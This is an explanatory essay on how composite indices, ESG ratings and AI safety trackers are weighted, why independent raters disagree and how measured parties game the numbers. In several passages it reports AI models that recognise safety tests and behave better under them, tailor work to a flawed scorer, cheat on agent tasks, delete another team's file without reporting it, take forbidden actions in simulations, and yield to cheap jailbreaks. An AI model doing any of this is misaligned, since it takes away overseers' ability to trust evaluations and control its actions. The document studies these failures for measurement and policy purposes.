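The JRC's *Sensitivity Analysis of the 2008 Environmental Performance Index* (Saisana and Saltelli, 2008) tested how such choices affect a real ranking by recalculating that year's EPI 40,000 times. The index ranked 149 countries on 25 indicators in six categories. The analysis varied the weights and the type of mean, added random error to the data, and switched on and off the EPI's rules for trimming extreme values and capping scores at the target.

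For half the countries, the official rank was within 15 places of the country's median rank in the simulations. For the rest, Saisana and Saltelli advise treating the official rank as merely indicative. Switzerland, the official winner, reached the top ten in only 31% of the simulations, while New Zealand, officially seventh, did so in 98%. Panama, officially 32nd, made the top ten in 73%. Denmark, officially 25th, ranged from 25th to 131st, even with the most extreme 5% of results at each end excluded.

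Some choices changed the rankings much more than others. Dropping the caps moved half of the countries by three places at most. Switching to a geometric mean across the six categories moved one country in ten by more than 18 places. Several of the alternative sets of weights each moved one in ten by more than 50 places.

The simulations probably exaggerate the uncertainty. The random error Saisana and Saltelli added to each indicator was as large as the typical difference between countries, which is a pessimistic assumption for data that statistical offices have checked. Even so, changing the weights had a larger effect than adding the error, and better data would not remove that effect.

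Later work supports this. *Composite environmental indices* (Stevens et al., 2023) describes a 2022 study by Pinar of how EPI ranks respond to alternative weights. Of the countries ranked, 67 would move by at least 30 places, and 37 of those by at least 50. The choice of weights can therefore change ranks a great deal, though most builders would never choose weights that move a country that far.

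Even the limits of a scale can change ranks. Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues (2024), in *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators*, rescaled one biodiversity indicator out of the 40 in the 2022 EPI. Its official limits were 0 and 1, but countries' values ranged only from 0.252 to 0.786. Resetting the limits to those two values, without changing the data or the weights, moved some countries up or down four places in the overall ranking and raised one country nine places within the section on ecosystems.

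This happens because narrower limits act as a hidden weight. The new scale is 0.534 wide instead of 1, so any difference between two countries produces 1.87 times as many points, just as if the builder had raised the weight by 87%. The European Union's ranking of digital progress has a similar weakness. To earn full marks for AI use in business, a country needed 75% of its firms to use AI, but the best country, Denmark, had reached only 24%. Kelemen and colleagues found that lowering the upper limit to 39% would have moved Denmark past Finland into first place overall.

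The 2008 audit also shows how far official weights can be from actual influence on the overall result. The EPI gave half its weight to environmental health and half to the state of ecosystems. Yet countries' overall ranks correlated at 0.90 with their ranks for health and only 0.29 with those for ecosystems, probably in large part because health scores were spread over a much wider range. Climate change carried a quarter of the total weight but correlated at just 0.18 with the overall result.

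Several of the EPI's categories were negatively correlated, so countries that did well on one tended to do worse on another. This is the main reason the EPI's ranks were so unstable. If one country is ahead of another in every category, it ranks higher whatever the weights, but if it leads on health and trails on biodiversity, their order depends on the weights. Saisana and Saltelli suggest that perhaps there should be no single measure of environmental performance.

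### Six grades for nine AI companies

The same exercise is possible on a small scale with the AI Safety Index for summer 2026. Seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains and gave each company a letter grade in every domain they covered. The Future of Life Institute converts the letters to numbers on the scale American universities use, where an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, and a plus or minus usually adds or subtracts 0.3. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight.

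The table lists the published letter grades in this order: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of very advanced AI), governance, and information sharing. The two means and the lowest value are calculated from those grades, and the last column gives the institute's own score.

| Company | Domain grades | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest | Published score |
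|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+, B−, B−, D+, B, B+ | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.3 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+, C, C+, D+, C, B− | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.3 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+, C, C, D, C−, B− | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.0 | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+, D−, C−, F, D+, D+ | 1.05 | 0 | 0 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F, C−, D−, F, F, D | 0.57 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F, C−, D−, F, D−, D | 0.68 | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |
| xAI | D−, F, D, F, F, D | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
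| DeepSeek | F, D−, F, F, F, D− | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F, F, F, F, F, D− | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes from current harms, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. Both have a D+ in existential safety, so they would tie if each company were judged by its worst domain. An arithmetic mean lets higher grades in other domains make up for that D+. If Anthropic's grade rose from B− to B+ in current harms and fell from D+ to D− in existential safety, its arithmetic mean would still be 2.55, but its geometric mean would drop from 2.45 to 2.28.

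All nine published scores are higher than the means calculated from the letter grades, apparently because the institute rounds scores down to the next grade instead of to the nearest one. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, is listed as a C+ (2.3), although it is closer to a B− (2.7). Neighbouring passing grades are 0.3 or 0.4 apart, so a letter should understate the score behind it by 0.15 to 0.2 on average. OpenAI's published score is 0.18 higher than the mean from its letters, which is within that range.

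This matters most for the six companies with an F in existential safety. The F counts as zero, which makes their geometric mean zero, but it can stand for any score below 0.7. If Meta's true score in that domain were 0.01, its geometric mean would be 0.54; at 0.1 it would be 0.80, and at 0.5 it would be 1.05. A geometric mean of the published letters therefore gives very little information about these six companies.

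Converting scores into letter grades can also make small changes look large. Between December 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, according to the Future of Life Institute, and its grade dropped from C+ to C. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C. Over the same period, the institute added two indicators and a reviewer, which could easily account for a difference of 0.03. The July edition also gives OpenAI's grade inconsistently, as C in the table and C+ in the text.

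Averaging letter grades is doubtful in any case, because letters show which of two companies did better but not by how much. The American conversion makes the step from F to D− worth 0.7 and the step from D− to D worth 0.3, but there is no evidence that the first step improves safety more than twice as much as the second. Another conversion could keep the grades in the same order and still change the averages. Neither mean is meaningful for such data by Ebert and Welsch's standard. Each reviewer also chose how to weigh the indicators within a domain, and not all reviewers graded every domain, so a domain with stricter reviewers will look worse for every company.

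Still, part of the ranking does not depend on how the grades are averaged. Anthropic's published grades equal or beat OpenAI's in all six domains, OpenAI's equal or beat Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's beat Meta's. No set of weights could reverse that order, and neither could any way of converting letters to numbers that gives better grades higher numbers. The one exception comes from the unpublished decimals. The institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead of Anthropic in risk assessment, so an index based almost entirely on that domain would put OpenAI first.

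The order is fragile lower in the ranking. Alibaba Cloud ties with Z.ai on five letter grades and beats it on the sixth, but Z.ai's published score is 0.01 higher.

The top of this table is steadier than the EPI's because the domains agree. When the letter grades are converted to numbers, the correlations between pairs of domains range from 0.60 to 0.97. This may be because companies that take safety seriously do so in every domain, or because every domain partly measures how much a company discloses. The institute says it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, and the four companies that did not return its survey are in the bottom four places. If disclosure explains most of the agreement, the index largely counts disclosure six times, and its stable ranking is weak evidence about safety.

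### An index that pays for refusals

Other indices score the models themselves. In *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a safety index built from five tests. Four are versions of public benchmarks: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The company developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which checks whether a model keeps refusing when the user tries common tricks to get round its safeguards.

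For each type of harm, the index measures the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of similar but harmless requests that it answers. Without the second measure, a model that refused everything would get the top score despite being useless. The index combines the two shares in what Artificial Analysis calls a refusal-weighted mean, which gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones.

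How far this solves the problem depends on the weights and the type of mean. If refusals carry two-thirds of the weight, for example, a model that refuses everything has an arithmetic mean of 67. A model that refuses half of the harmful requests and answers 98% of the harmless ones has a mean of 66, so the model that refuses everything still ranks higher. With a geometric mean and the same weights, the model that refuses everything scores 0 and the other scores 63. Neither ranking is obviously wrong. A hospital choosing an assistant would have no use for a model that never answers, but a regulator worried about weapons might prefer it to one that helps with half of the harmful requests.

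The index avoids some hard weighting decisions by leaving subjects out. Its first version covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It omits bias, manipulation and political slant, where people disagree about the right answer, and privacy, where much depends on context. This makes the score easier to interpret, because the two rates cover the same kinds of harm and both are percentages of requests. It also makes the index's name too broad, since the score doesn't measure whether a model would deceive its developer or sabotage its work.

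Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but it runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without separate safety filters. These are the conditions under which a determined attacker would use each type. A business that adds its own filters to an open-weight model should expect more refusals than the score indicates.

### One score or a dashboard

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether to combine a set of indicators into a single number. The OECD handbook calls the two sides aggregators and non-aggregators. Aggregators believe that a summary figure can capture something real, and that it attracts press coverage and, through it, politicians' attention. Non-aggregators would stop at a well-chosen set of indicators, mainly because they regard the weights used to combine them as arbitrary.

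The best-known case for keeping the measures separate came from a commission that the French president Nicolas Sarkozy set up in 2008 under the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi. Its 2009 report compared a single index of sustainability to a car instrument that adds the speed to the amount of petrol left in the tank. The sum is useless to a driver, who needs both numbers. The commission recommended a small dashboard, with separate physical indicators for the environment and a clear signal of how close the world is to dangerous levels of damage. It also conceded that dashboards lack the appeal of a single headline figure, which had contributed much to the success of gross domestic product.

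AI safety also has dashboards, such as the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour. It lists results from 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas. In November 2026 it reported that a single jailbreak attempt had a 5.7% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, and a 6.2% chance for biological weapons. The same model cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks. The average of the three figures is 6.6%, but this isn't the probability of any of these outcomes. It is little use to someone who is worried about terrorism and needs the first two figures, or to someone who is about to let the model write software and needs the third.

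Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna use a similar problem in financial regulation to warn against averages. The European Systemic Risk Board, which looks for threats to the EU's financial system, tracks a dashboard of indicators for 28 countries. No pair of indicators was reliably correlated at all four dates examined, and some pairs moved in opposite directions. The usual treatment of extreme values would also have obscured the cases the board exists to notice. The cost of insuring government debt, for example, averaged 574 on the board's scale but exceeded 12,000 in the worst case. Similarly, an AI regulator needs to find the one model with an alarming result.

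Dashboards have weaknesses too. A reader given 17 benchmarks will weight them somehow, perhaps by looking only at the first three, and nobody else can check those weights. A company can advertise whichever result makes it look best. A composite's weights are at least written down, so if two composites with different weights disagree, readers can find out why.

A composite score is still useful to a newspaper or an investor who wants a rough ranking of companies, provided the ranking stays much the same under reasonable changes to the weights, as the top of the Future of Life Institute's table does. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a model needs the separate results, because in an average, a good record on privacy could hide a failure on biological weapons. Refusing to let a good result in one area offset a serious failure in another is the position of strong sustainability, and the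 argument for it is at least as good for catastrophic risks as it was for the ozone layer.

Anyone who publishes a single AI safety score could let outsiders audit it, as the EPI's builders do. In 2008 they released enough data for Saisana and Saltelli to reproduce the whole index and vary its assumptions. The Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence behind its grades but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot test how much a company's place depends on who graded which domain. Releasing those grades without names would make that test possible and would take the institute very little effort.

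## Why independent raters disagree

Changing the weights within one index can move a country by dozens of places. Separate teams also choose different indicators and data, so their rankings can differ even more. Stevens et al. compared ten environmental rankings of countries, including the EPI and the ecological footprint, which estimates how much of nature a population needs to supply what it consumes and absorb its waste. With ranks rescaled from 0 to 100, a country's positions in the 2018 versions of these two rankings differed by 45 places on average. Two random rankings would differ by about 33 places and two exactly opposite ones by 50, so the EPI and footprint rankings were closer to opposite than to unrelated.

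Much of the disagreement arises because the teams count different things as environmental. Four of the ten indices, including the EPI, mix measures of nature with measures of human welfare or policy, such as access to safe sanitation. The other six cover only the condition of nature and the pressures on it. The four mixed indices agreed with one another but correlated negatively or not at all with the environment-only indices.

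Niger and New Zealand nearly swap ranks between two indices. Only 13% of Niger's people have basic sanitation, and the country consumes little. On a scale where 0 is the best rank and 100 the worst, a mixed index that includes life expectancy puts New Zealand at 21 and Niger at 90. An index of environmental damage relative to each country's resources puts New Zealand at 96 and Niger at 2. Both indices use statistically derived weights, so the type of weighting does not explain the reversal. Stevens et al. conclude that the choice of concept and indicators probably matters more than the weights. The ten indices date from between 1999 and 2021, but the EPI also correlated negatively with the environment-only indices published in the same year.

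Both rankings can be accurate, but they answer different questions, and using one to answer the other's question is misleading. A director of two New Zealand dairy organisations cited the country's high place in the Legatum Prosperity Index as evidence that its farming does little environmental harm. The environmental part of that index includes survey answers about whether people are satisfied with their water.

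### Splitting a disagreement into three parts

ESG raters also disagree, and researchers have measured how much each cause contributes to the disagreement. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' 2014 ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The average was 0.53 for environmental scores, 0.42 for social scores and 0.30 for governance scores. By comparison, credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. A company in the top tenth of one agency's ESG list could be below average on another's.

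Berg and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement. Scope divergence arises when one agency includes a topic, such as lobbying, that another leaves out. Measurement divergence arises when two agencies assess the same topic with different indicators. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. Weight divergence arises when two agencies give the same topic different importance.

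Suppose two agencies rate one company out of 100:

| Topic | Agency A's score | A's weight | Agency B's score | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour practices | 80 | 0.5 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Water use | 40 | 0.3 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Lobbying | 60 | 0.2 | Not covered | 0 |
| Tax | Not covered | 0 | 30 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **64** | | **38** | |

A's total is 26 points higher than B's. Lobbying adds 12 points to A's total and tax adds 6 to B's, so scope accounts for 6 points of the gap. The agencies' labour scores differ by 40 points, and labour has an average weight of 0.45, so measurement accounts for 18. A also gives labour 0.1 more weight than B does, and water 0.1 less. Multiplying these differences by the average scores, 60 for labour and 40 for water, gives 6 − 4 = 2 points for weights. If the two agencies adopted identical weights, most of the gap would remain.

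Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and averaged the indicators in each. They then looked for the weights that best reproduced each agency's published ratings. These weights explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in the ratings, which was good enough to split the disagreement by source. Measurement contributed 56%, scope 38% and weights 6%.

Weights explain only a small share of the disagreement, which is surprising because the agencies have different priorities. One agency, KLD, gave the most weight to climate risk, product safety and pay, while Moody's gave the most to diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. Weights seemed to matter more in the audit of the 2008 EPI, where changing them moved some countries a long way. One likely reason is that the auditors tested how far ranks could move under very different weights, whereas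 Berg and colleagues studied why real agencies differed. Another is that the EPI's categories were negatively correlated, which made its ranks especially sensitive to weights.

Some of the measurement gaps concern plain facts, such as whether the same person is both chair and chief executive. This is a matter of public record, yet the agencies' scores on it correlated at only 0.59. On lobbying and indigenous rights, some pairs of agencies' scores were negatively correlated. The agencies also showed a rater effect, similar to the halo effect in psychology, in which a company that scored well with an agency in one category tended to score well with that agency in the others. The effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the company and the category.

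The split between scope and measurement depends on how broad the categories are. If only identical indicators counted as covering the same topic, the agencies would have no topics in common and all of their disagreement would be about scope. Berg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with 26 categories from an accounting standards board, and with data from 2017, and got similar results.

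### What the EU requires and what investors do

The EU regulates what ESG rating providers disclose but lets them choose their methods. Regulation 2024/3005, which has applied since July 2026, requires providers operating in the EU to obtain authorisation from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, or to qualify through a separate route for foreign firms. Providers must publish their methods and main assumptions, and state whether a rating covers the financial risk to the company, the company's effect on the world, or both. A provider that merges environmental, social and governance scores into one rating must disclose each score's weight. The regulation forbids public authorities to interfere with the content of ratings or methods.

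These rules should make differences in scope easier to see, which would have helped a reader comparing Niger's two ranks. Publishing the three main weights will probably help less, since weights were the smallest source of disagreement. Differences in measurement may well persist, because two agencies can describe their methods accurately and still score the same company differently.

*Investors increasingly look beyond ESG ratings scores, says ERM* (Sustainability Online, 2026) covers a study of investment professionals by the ERM Sustainability Institute. Investors in the study now treat the headline score as "one input among many" and prefer to analyse the underlying data themselves. They have also become more selective about providers, comparing price, coverage and expertise in particular topics. Using the underlying data lets investors choose the scope and weights, but any measurement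 errors in the data remain.

### The same developers on three AI trackers

AI safety now has several independent trackers, and they measure different things. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, scores each model by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak with the group's own tools, so a higher cost means a safer model. An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions.

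Gray Swan reports how often a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards, and how often an agent cheats on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the cheating test, which uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it. Artificial Analysis measures how often models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, and the Future of Life Institute's panel grades company practice.

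The table shows FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's launch results beside the Future of Life Institute's grades from summer 2026. The FAR.AI figures are from July, and the Gray Swan figures are from the tracker's launch in December.

| Developer | FAR.AI: price of a universal jailbreak | Gray Swan: share of runs with cheating | Future of Life Institute: overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over $14,000 (Claude Fable 5) | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2), 14.1% (Claude Opus 5) | C+ |
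| OpenAI | Over $14,000 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) | C |
| Google DeepMind | Under $300 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | C |
| xAI | $58 (Grok 4.5) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | F |

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the top two models, so $14,000 is an estimated minimum. The Grok 4.5 price is for an attack that worked in every domain tested, and an attack on cybersecurity alone cost $24. All these figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

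The trackers agree more than the ESG agencies' record would suggest. All three put Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two when each developer is ranked by its best model. Three unrelated rankings of four companies would agree on the top two one time in 36. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before either of the other trackers published these results, so its reviewers could not have relied on them. A common cause, such as a large safety budget, could explain the agreement. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment.

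But four companies make a very small sample, and the table doesn't show the large differences between models. Google DeepMind's two cheating rates are further apart than the best rates of any two developers in the table. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, which tied with Fable 5.2. Even that 4.1% is uncertain, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. FAR.AI and Gray Swan's cheating test have no model in common in the table, so their results can't confirm each other.

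The ranking also changes with the hazard, so a developer's position on one hazard is a poor guide to its position on another. Gray Swan tests whether hidden instructions in the material an agent reads can take control of it. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the strongest on that test, although they cheated more than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Where the AI trackers differ

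The AI trackers differ most obviously in scope, as the EPI and the ecological footprint did. A company could have an excellent whistleblowing policy and a model whose safeguards can be broken for $58. Even the tests of safeguards differ in scope. A model that refused every request would look perfect to FAR.AI, which doesn't count harmless requests, but would lose points with Artificial Analysis.

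Where the trackers cover the same topic, they measure it differently. For biological weapons, Gray Swan reports a 2.9% chance that one attempt breaks GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards, compared with 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If a model's chance is 3% and attempts are independent, 23 attempts are enough to make at least one break more likely than not. FAR.AI could still find no universal jailbreak for that model, because that would require an attack that works on three-quarters of requests. Gray Swan's result would then suggest that the safeguards fail regularly, while FAR.AI's would suggest that they had held.

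Testers can also get opposite results from the same model when different safeguards are switched on. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes tests of several configurations of one OpenAI model. On one biological misuse test, every version with the full public safeguards refused all the requests, while an early version without the separate filters around the model rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every time. A reader given only the model's name and a refusal rate could not tell which safeguards were on during the test.

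Comparisons of model behaviour need the same care. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra took forbidden actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Gray Swan's low cheating rate for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't contradict this, because Gray Swan tested a later model on different tasks. The institute had also switched off the filters that would normally block such actions.

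Weights matter less so far, since FAR.AI and Gray Swan report separate results for separate hazards. They matter more in the Future of Life Institute's index, which may also have a halo effect, where a reviewer's general opinion of a company influences every grade. That would help explain why the domains agree so closely. The institute could check this with the reviewers' individual grades. If grades in two domains agree more closely when they come from the same reviewer than when they come from different reviewers, a halo effect is probably part of the reason.

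### What a regulator can do with the disagreement

A regulator could require every tester to use one method. This would help developers as well as readers, because conflicting ratings give a company mixed signals about what to improve, which Berg and colleagues warn may lead companies to invest too little. FAR.AI also argues for a common measure, saying that developers have mostly described their safeguards in their own terms and compared each model with their previous one. It proposes a minimum standard based on defences that other developers already use, which governments could require when they buy AI systems.

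Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against standardising ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure, leave it open to manipulation by companies, and discourage research into better ones. All three concerns apply to AI, where tests become outdated much faster. Credit agencies agree closely partly because they all predict the same event, a default. Berg (2025) notes that ESG has no single outcome of this kind. A company's safety practice has no such outcome either. Raters can agree much more easily on whether an attack on a specified safeguard succeeded, so a common method makes more sense for testing safeguards than for grading companies.

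Requiring disclosure of methods would be less burdensome and leave room for better tests. The SecureBio results show that a regulator should first demand the exact model version and which safeguards were on. For any test of safeguards, readers also need the number of attempts and the definition of success. Without such details, even experts struggle to explain why raters disagree. Berg and colleagues had to interview rating agencies whose descriptions of their indicators were missing or inadequate.

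Full publication would let developers train on the test items, a problem that ESG agencies don't have. Gray Swan keeps its items private for this reason, and FAR.AI withholds some of its attacks. A regulator could require testers to publish the conditions of a test and show the items only to inspectors. It could also standardise the information that developers give to testers. This is close to Berg's view that companies' disclosures should follow a common standard while raters remain free to interpret them.

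There is also a case for keeping several methods and studying the spread. A regulator who had required everyone to measure Newfoundland's cod by catch rates, for example, would have lost the warning from the research surveys. Several noisy ratings can also be more reliable together than any one of them. If k raters measure the same quality with unrelated errors, and their ratings correlate at r, the share of variation in their average that reflects that quality is

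reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

ESG ratings correlate at r = 0.54 on average, so one rating has a reliability of 0.54 and the average of six has a reliability of 0.88. The true gain is probably smaller, because agencies that read the same company reports are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Averaging only helps when the raters are measuring the same thing. The average of the EPI and the ecological footprint would put most countries near the middle, and readers would learn little from it about welfare or damage to nature.

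For safeguards against catastrophic misuse, a regulator should pay most attention to the worst result. If one of six testers breaks a model's safeguards, the weakness exists, and averaging the six results would make it look small. The regulator should have another tester repeat the attack, in case the first misjudged the model's answers. If the attack works again, the developer has something to fix, whatever the other five reported.

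## How measured parties improve the number without improving the result

Many companies and governments have a stake in their sustainability figures, because a legal limit, an award or a payment depends on them. Goodhart's law predicts that these figures will become less reliable, but not how. Environmental researchers have documented four ways. A carmaker can tune its cars to the test, and a city can keep its air cleaner on the days when the monitor runs. Officials can report a reading just below a limit. A chemical plant that is paid to destroy a pollutant can make more of it to destroy.

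### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

The official fuel consumption of a European car comes from a laboratory test in which the car follows a set pattern of speeds. According to the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2016), a research organisation, new cars in 2001 emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the test. By 2015, the gap had grown to about 42%.

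A growing gap between official and on-road emissions makes progress look faster than it is. Suppose the official figure fell from 100 to 70 over those years. Emissions on the road would have fallen only from 109 to 99, so two-thirds of the official improvement would not have happened on the road. The ICCT estimated that drivers saw less than half of the official reduction.

A gap like this can grow without fraud. Engineers know from a published test which speeds and conditions count, and they can legally tune a car to do well in them. Volkswagen went further. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software that Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed on certain diesel cars. It detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen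 oxides. Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015) reported that the first allegations covered about 482,000 cars.

The nearest AI equivalent of legal tuning is contamination, which happens when test questions and their answers end up in a model's training data. Developers train on huge amounts of text from the web, where many benchmarks are public, so a model can learn the answers without anyone planning it. If a model would answer a share a of new questions correctly, and it has memorised a share c of the test, its expected score is

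score = a + c × (1 − a)

A model with a true accuracy of 60% that has memorised a fifth of the test scores 68%. The same leak helps weak models more than strong ones, raising a model at 30% to 44% but a model at 90% only to 92%. Contamination therefore makes models look both better and more alike.

Keeping questions secret, as Gray Swan does, prevents this kind of leak, but a model can also tailor its work to the scoring during the test. In the LessWrong forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task with known flaws in its scoring. The model did an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the scorer measured, and it optimised its solution for the test data. A user with other data would probably benefit less, much like a driver whose daily route is very different from the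 laboratory cycle.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

Many American air monitors run only one day in six. The schedule is fixed, so a factory or a city can work out when the next reading is due. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellites to measure pollution on the other five days.

Slashdot's *Poorly Devised Regulation Lets Firms Pollute With Abandon* (2021) reports that Zou compiled satellite readings of the air around 1,200 monitoring sites for every day from 2001 to 2013. Between 30% and 50% of the sites reported only once every six days, and the air near them was 1.6% cleaner on monitored days. Weekends can't explain this, because a six-day cycle falls on every day of the week in turn. When a station closed, pollution on the days it would have monitored rose to the level of the other days, which is strong evidence that the schedule caused the difference.

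On average the error is small. If pollution is 10 on unmonitored days and 9.84 on monitored ones, the true average is 9.97, and the monitor understates it by 1.3%. But the gap between monitored and unmonitored days grew when pollution was high and a city was at risk of breaking the federal standard, which is when regulators most need an accurate reading. Zou also found that cities issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests local governments helped coordinate the cuts. The American Economic Association, which published the study, notes that the counties with the largest gaps were closely associated with mining and wood product manufacturing.

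A city can also avoid a bad reading without cleaning the air. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether more than 1,300 monitors across the United States tended to stop recording when forecasts predicted bad air. They found clusters of monitors with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model that behaves differently when it recognises a test creates a similar problem. OpenAI acknowledged this in *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December. According to the summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), the company's newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and may then give the answers evaluators expect.

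To see what this does to a score, let u be how often a model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and s how often it does so when it suspects one. If it suspects a test in a share t of test runs and a share d of real use, then

misbehaviour in tests = t × s + (1 − t) × u

misbehaviour in use = d × s + (1 − d) × u

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the cases it classifies as tests and 30% of all others, and it mistakes 4% of real use for tests. It then misbehaves in about 29% of real use. If it recognises 40% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 20%. If its successor differs only in recognising 80% of tests, the measured rate falls to 10%. The developer can then report that it has halved misbehaviour, although the rate in real use is still 29%.

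This makes even a trend unreliable, because the error changes as models get better at recognising tests, which can happen quickly. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near the level of American models in a few months. The reasoning of one, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, included a remark that a test scenario was probably fictional.

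The effect can also make a model look worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compares how six models responded to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task, both in safety tests and in similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

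Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models were told. Telling the agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. A score can therefore depend on what the model infers the tester wants, which the formulas above simplify to a yes-or-no suspicion. This experiment is firmer evidence than the comparison with real use, where some of the gap could come from other differences between the test and the real decision.

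In an informal experiment by peralice, Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs in a test environment. The rate fell to 7% after peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). These results may fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding, despite appearing to contradict it, because the line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. The experiment covered one environment and took a few days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

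Other evidence suggests that evaluation awareness makes models look safer. A study by the AI company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which Bharadwaj summarises on the Alignment Forum, found that newer open-weight models mention being tested more often and that this inflates their measured safety. Even the direction of the error varies between models and tests, so a regulator can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

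### Readings just under the limit

Chinese cities began publishing a daily air pollution index in 2000, and the government counted any day at 100 or below as a "blue sky" day. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* reports that from 2003, a city needed blue skies on at least 80% of the days in a year, among other criteria, to qualify for a national environmental award. In 2007 the threshold rose to 85%, or 311 days in an ordinary year. A city with 305 blue sky days could meet this requirement by moving six readings from just above 100 to just below it.

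Researchers can detect this without knowing the true readings. Natural variation should produce about as many days at 101 to 105 as at 96 to 100. If the number of days drops sharply above 100, somebody has probably interfered. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* found a significant break of this kind in the official figures for 37 large cities between 2000 and 2009. Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, found dubious readings around the limit in about half of the cities they studied, most often on days when an anomaly was hardest to notice.

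Some bunching just under the limit could be honest, since a city can produce it by closing a few factories when the index approaches 100. But this can hardly explain the most extreme cases, because the weather also affects the readings and a city can't control it. According to Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*, the consultant Steven Andrews found that Chengdu had 52 days just under the limit in 2007 and none just over it.

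In *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation*, Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020) estimated that Beijing had manipulated between 4% and 16.8% of its reported blue-sky days each year from 2001 to 2010, about 208 days in all, or 21 a year. Most of its reported blue-sky days were probably genuine, but an extra 21 a year would be enough for many cities to reach their annual target.

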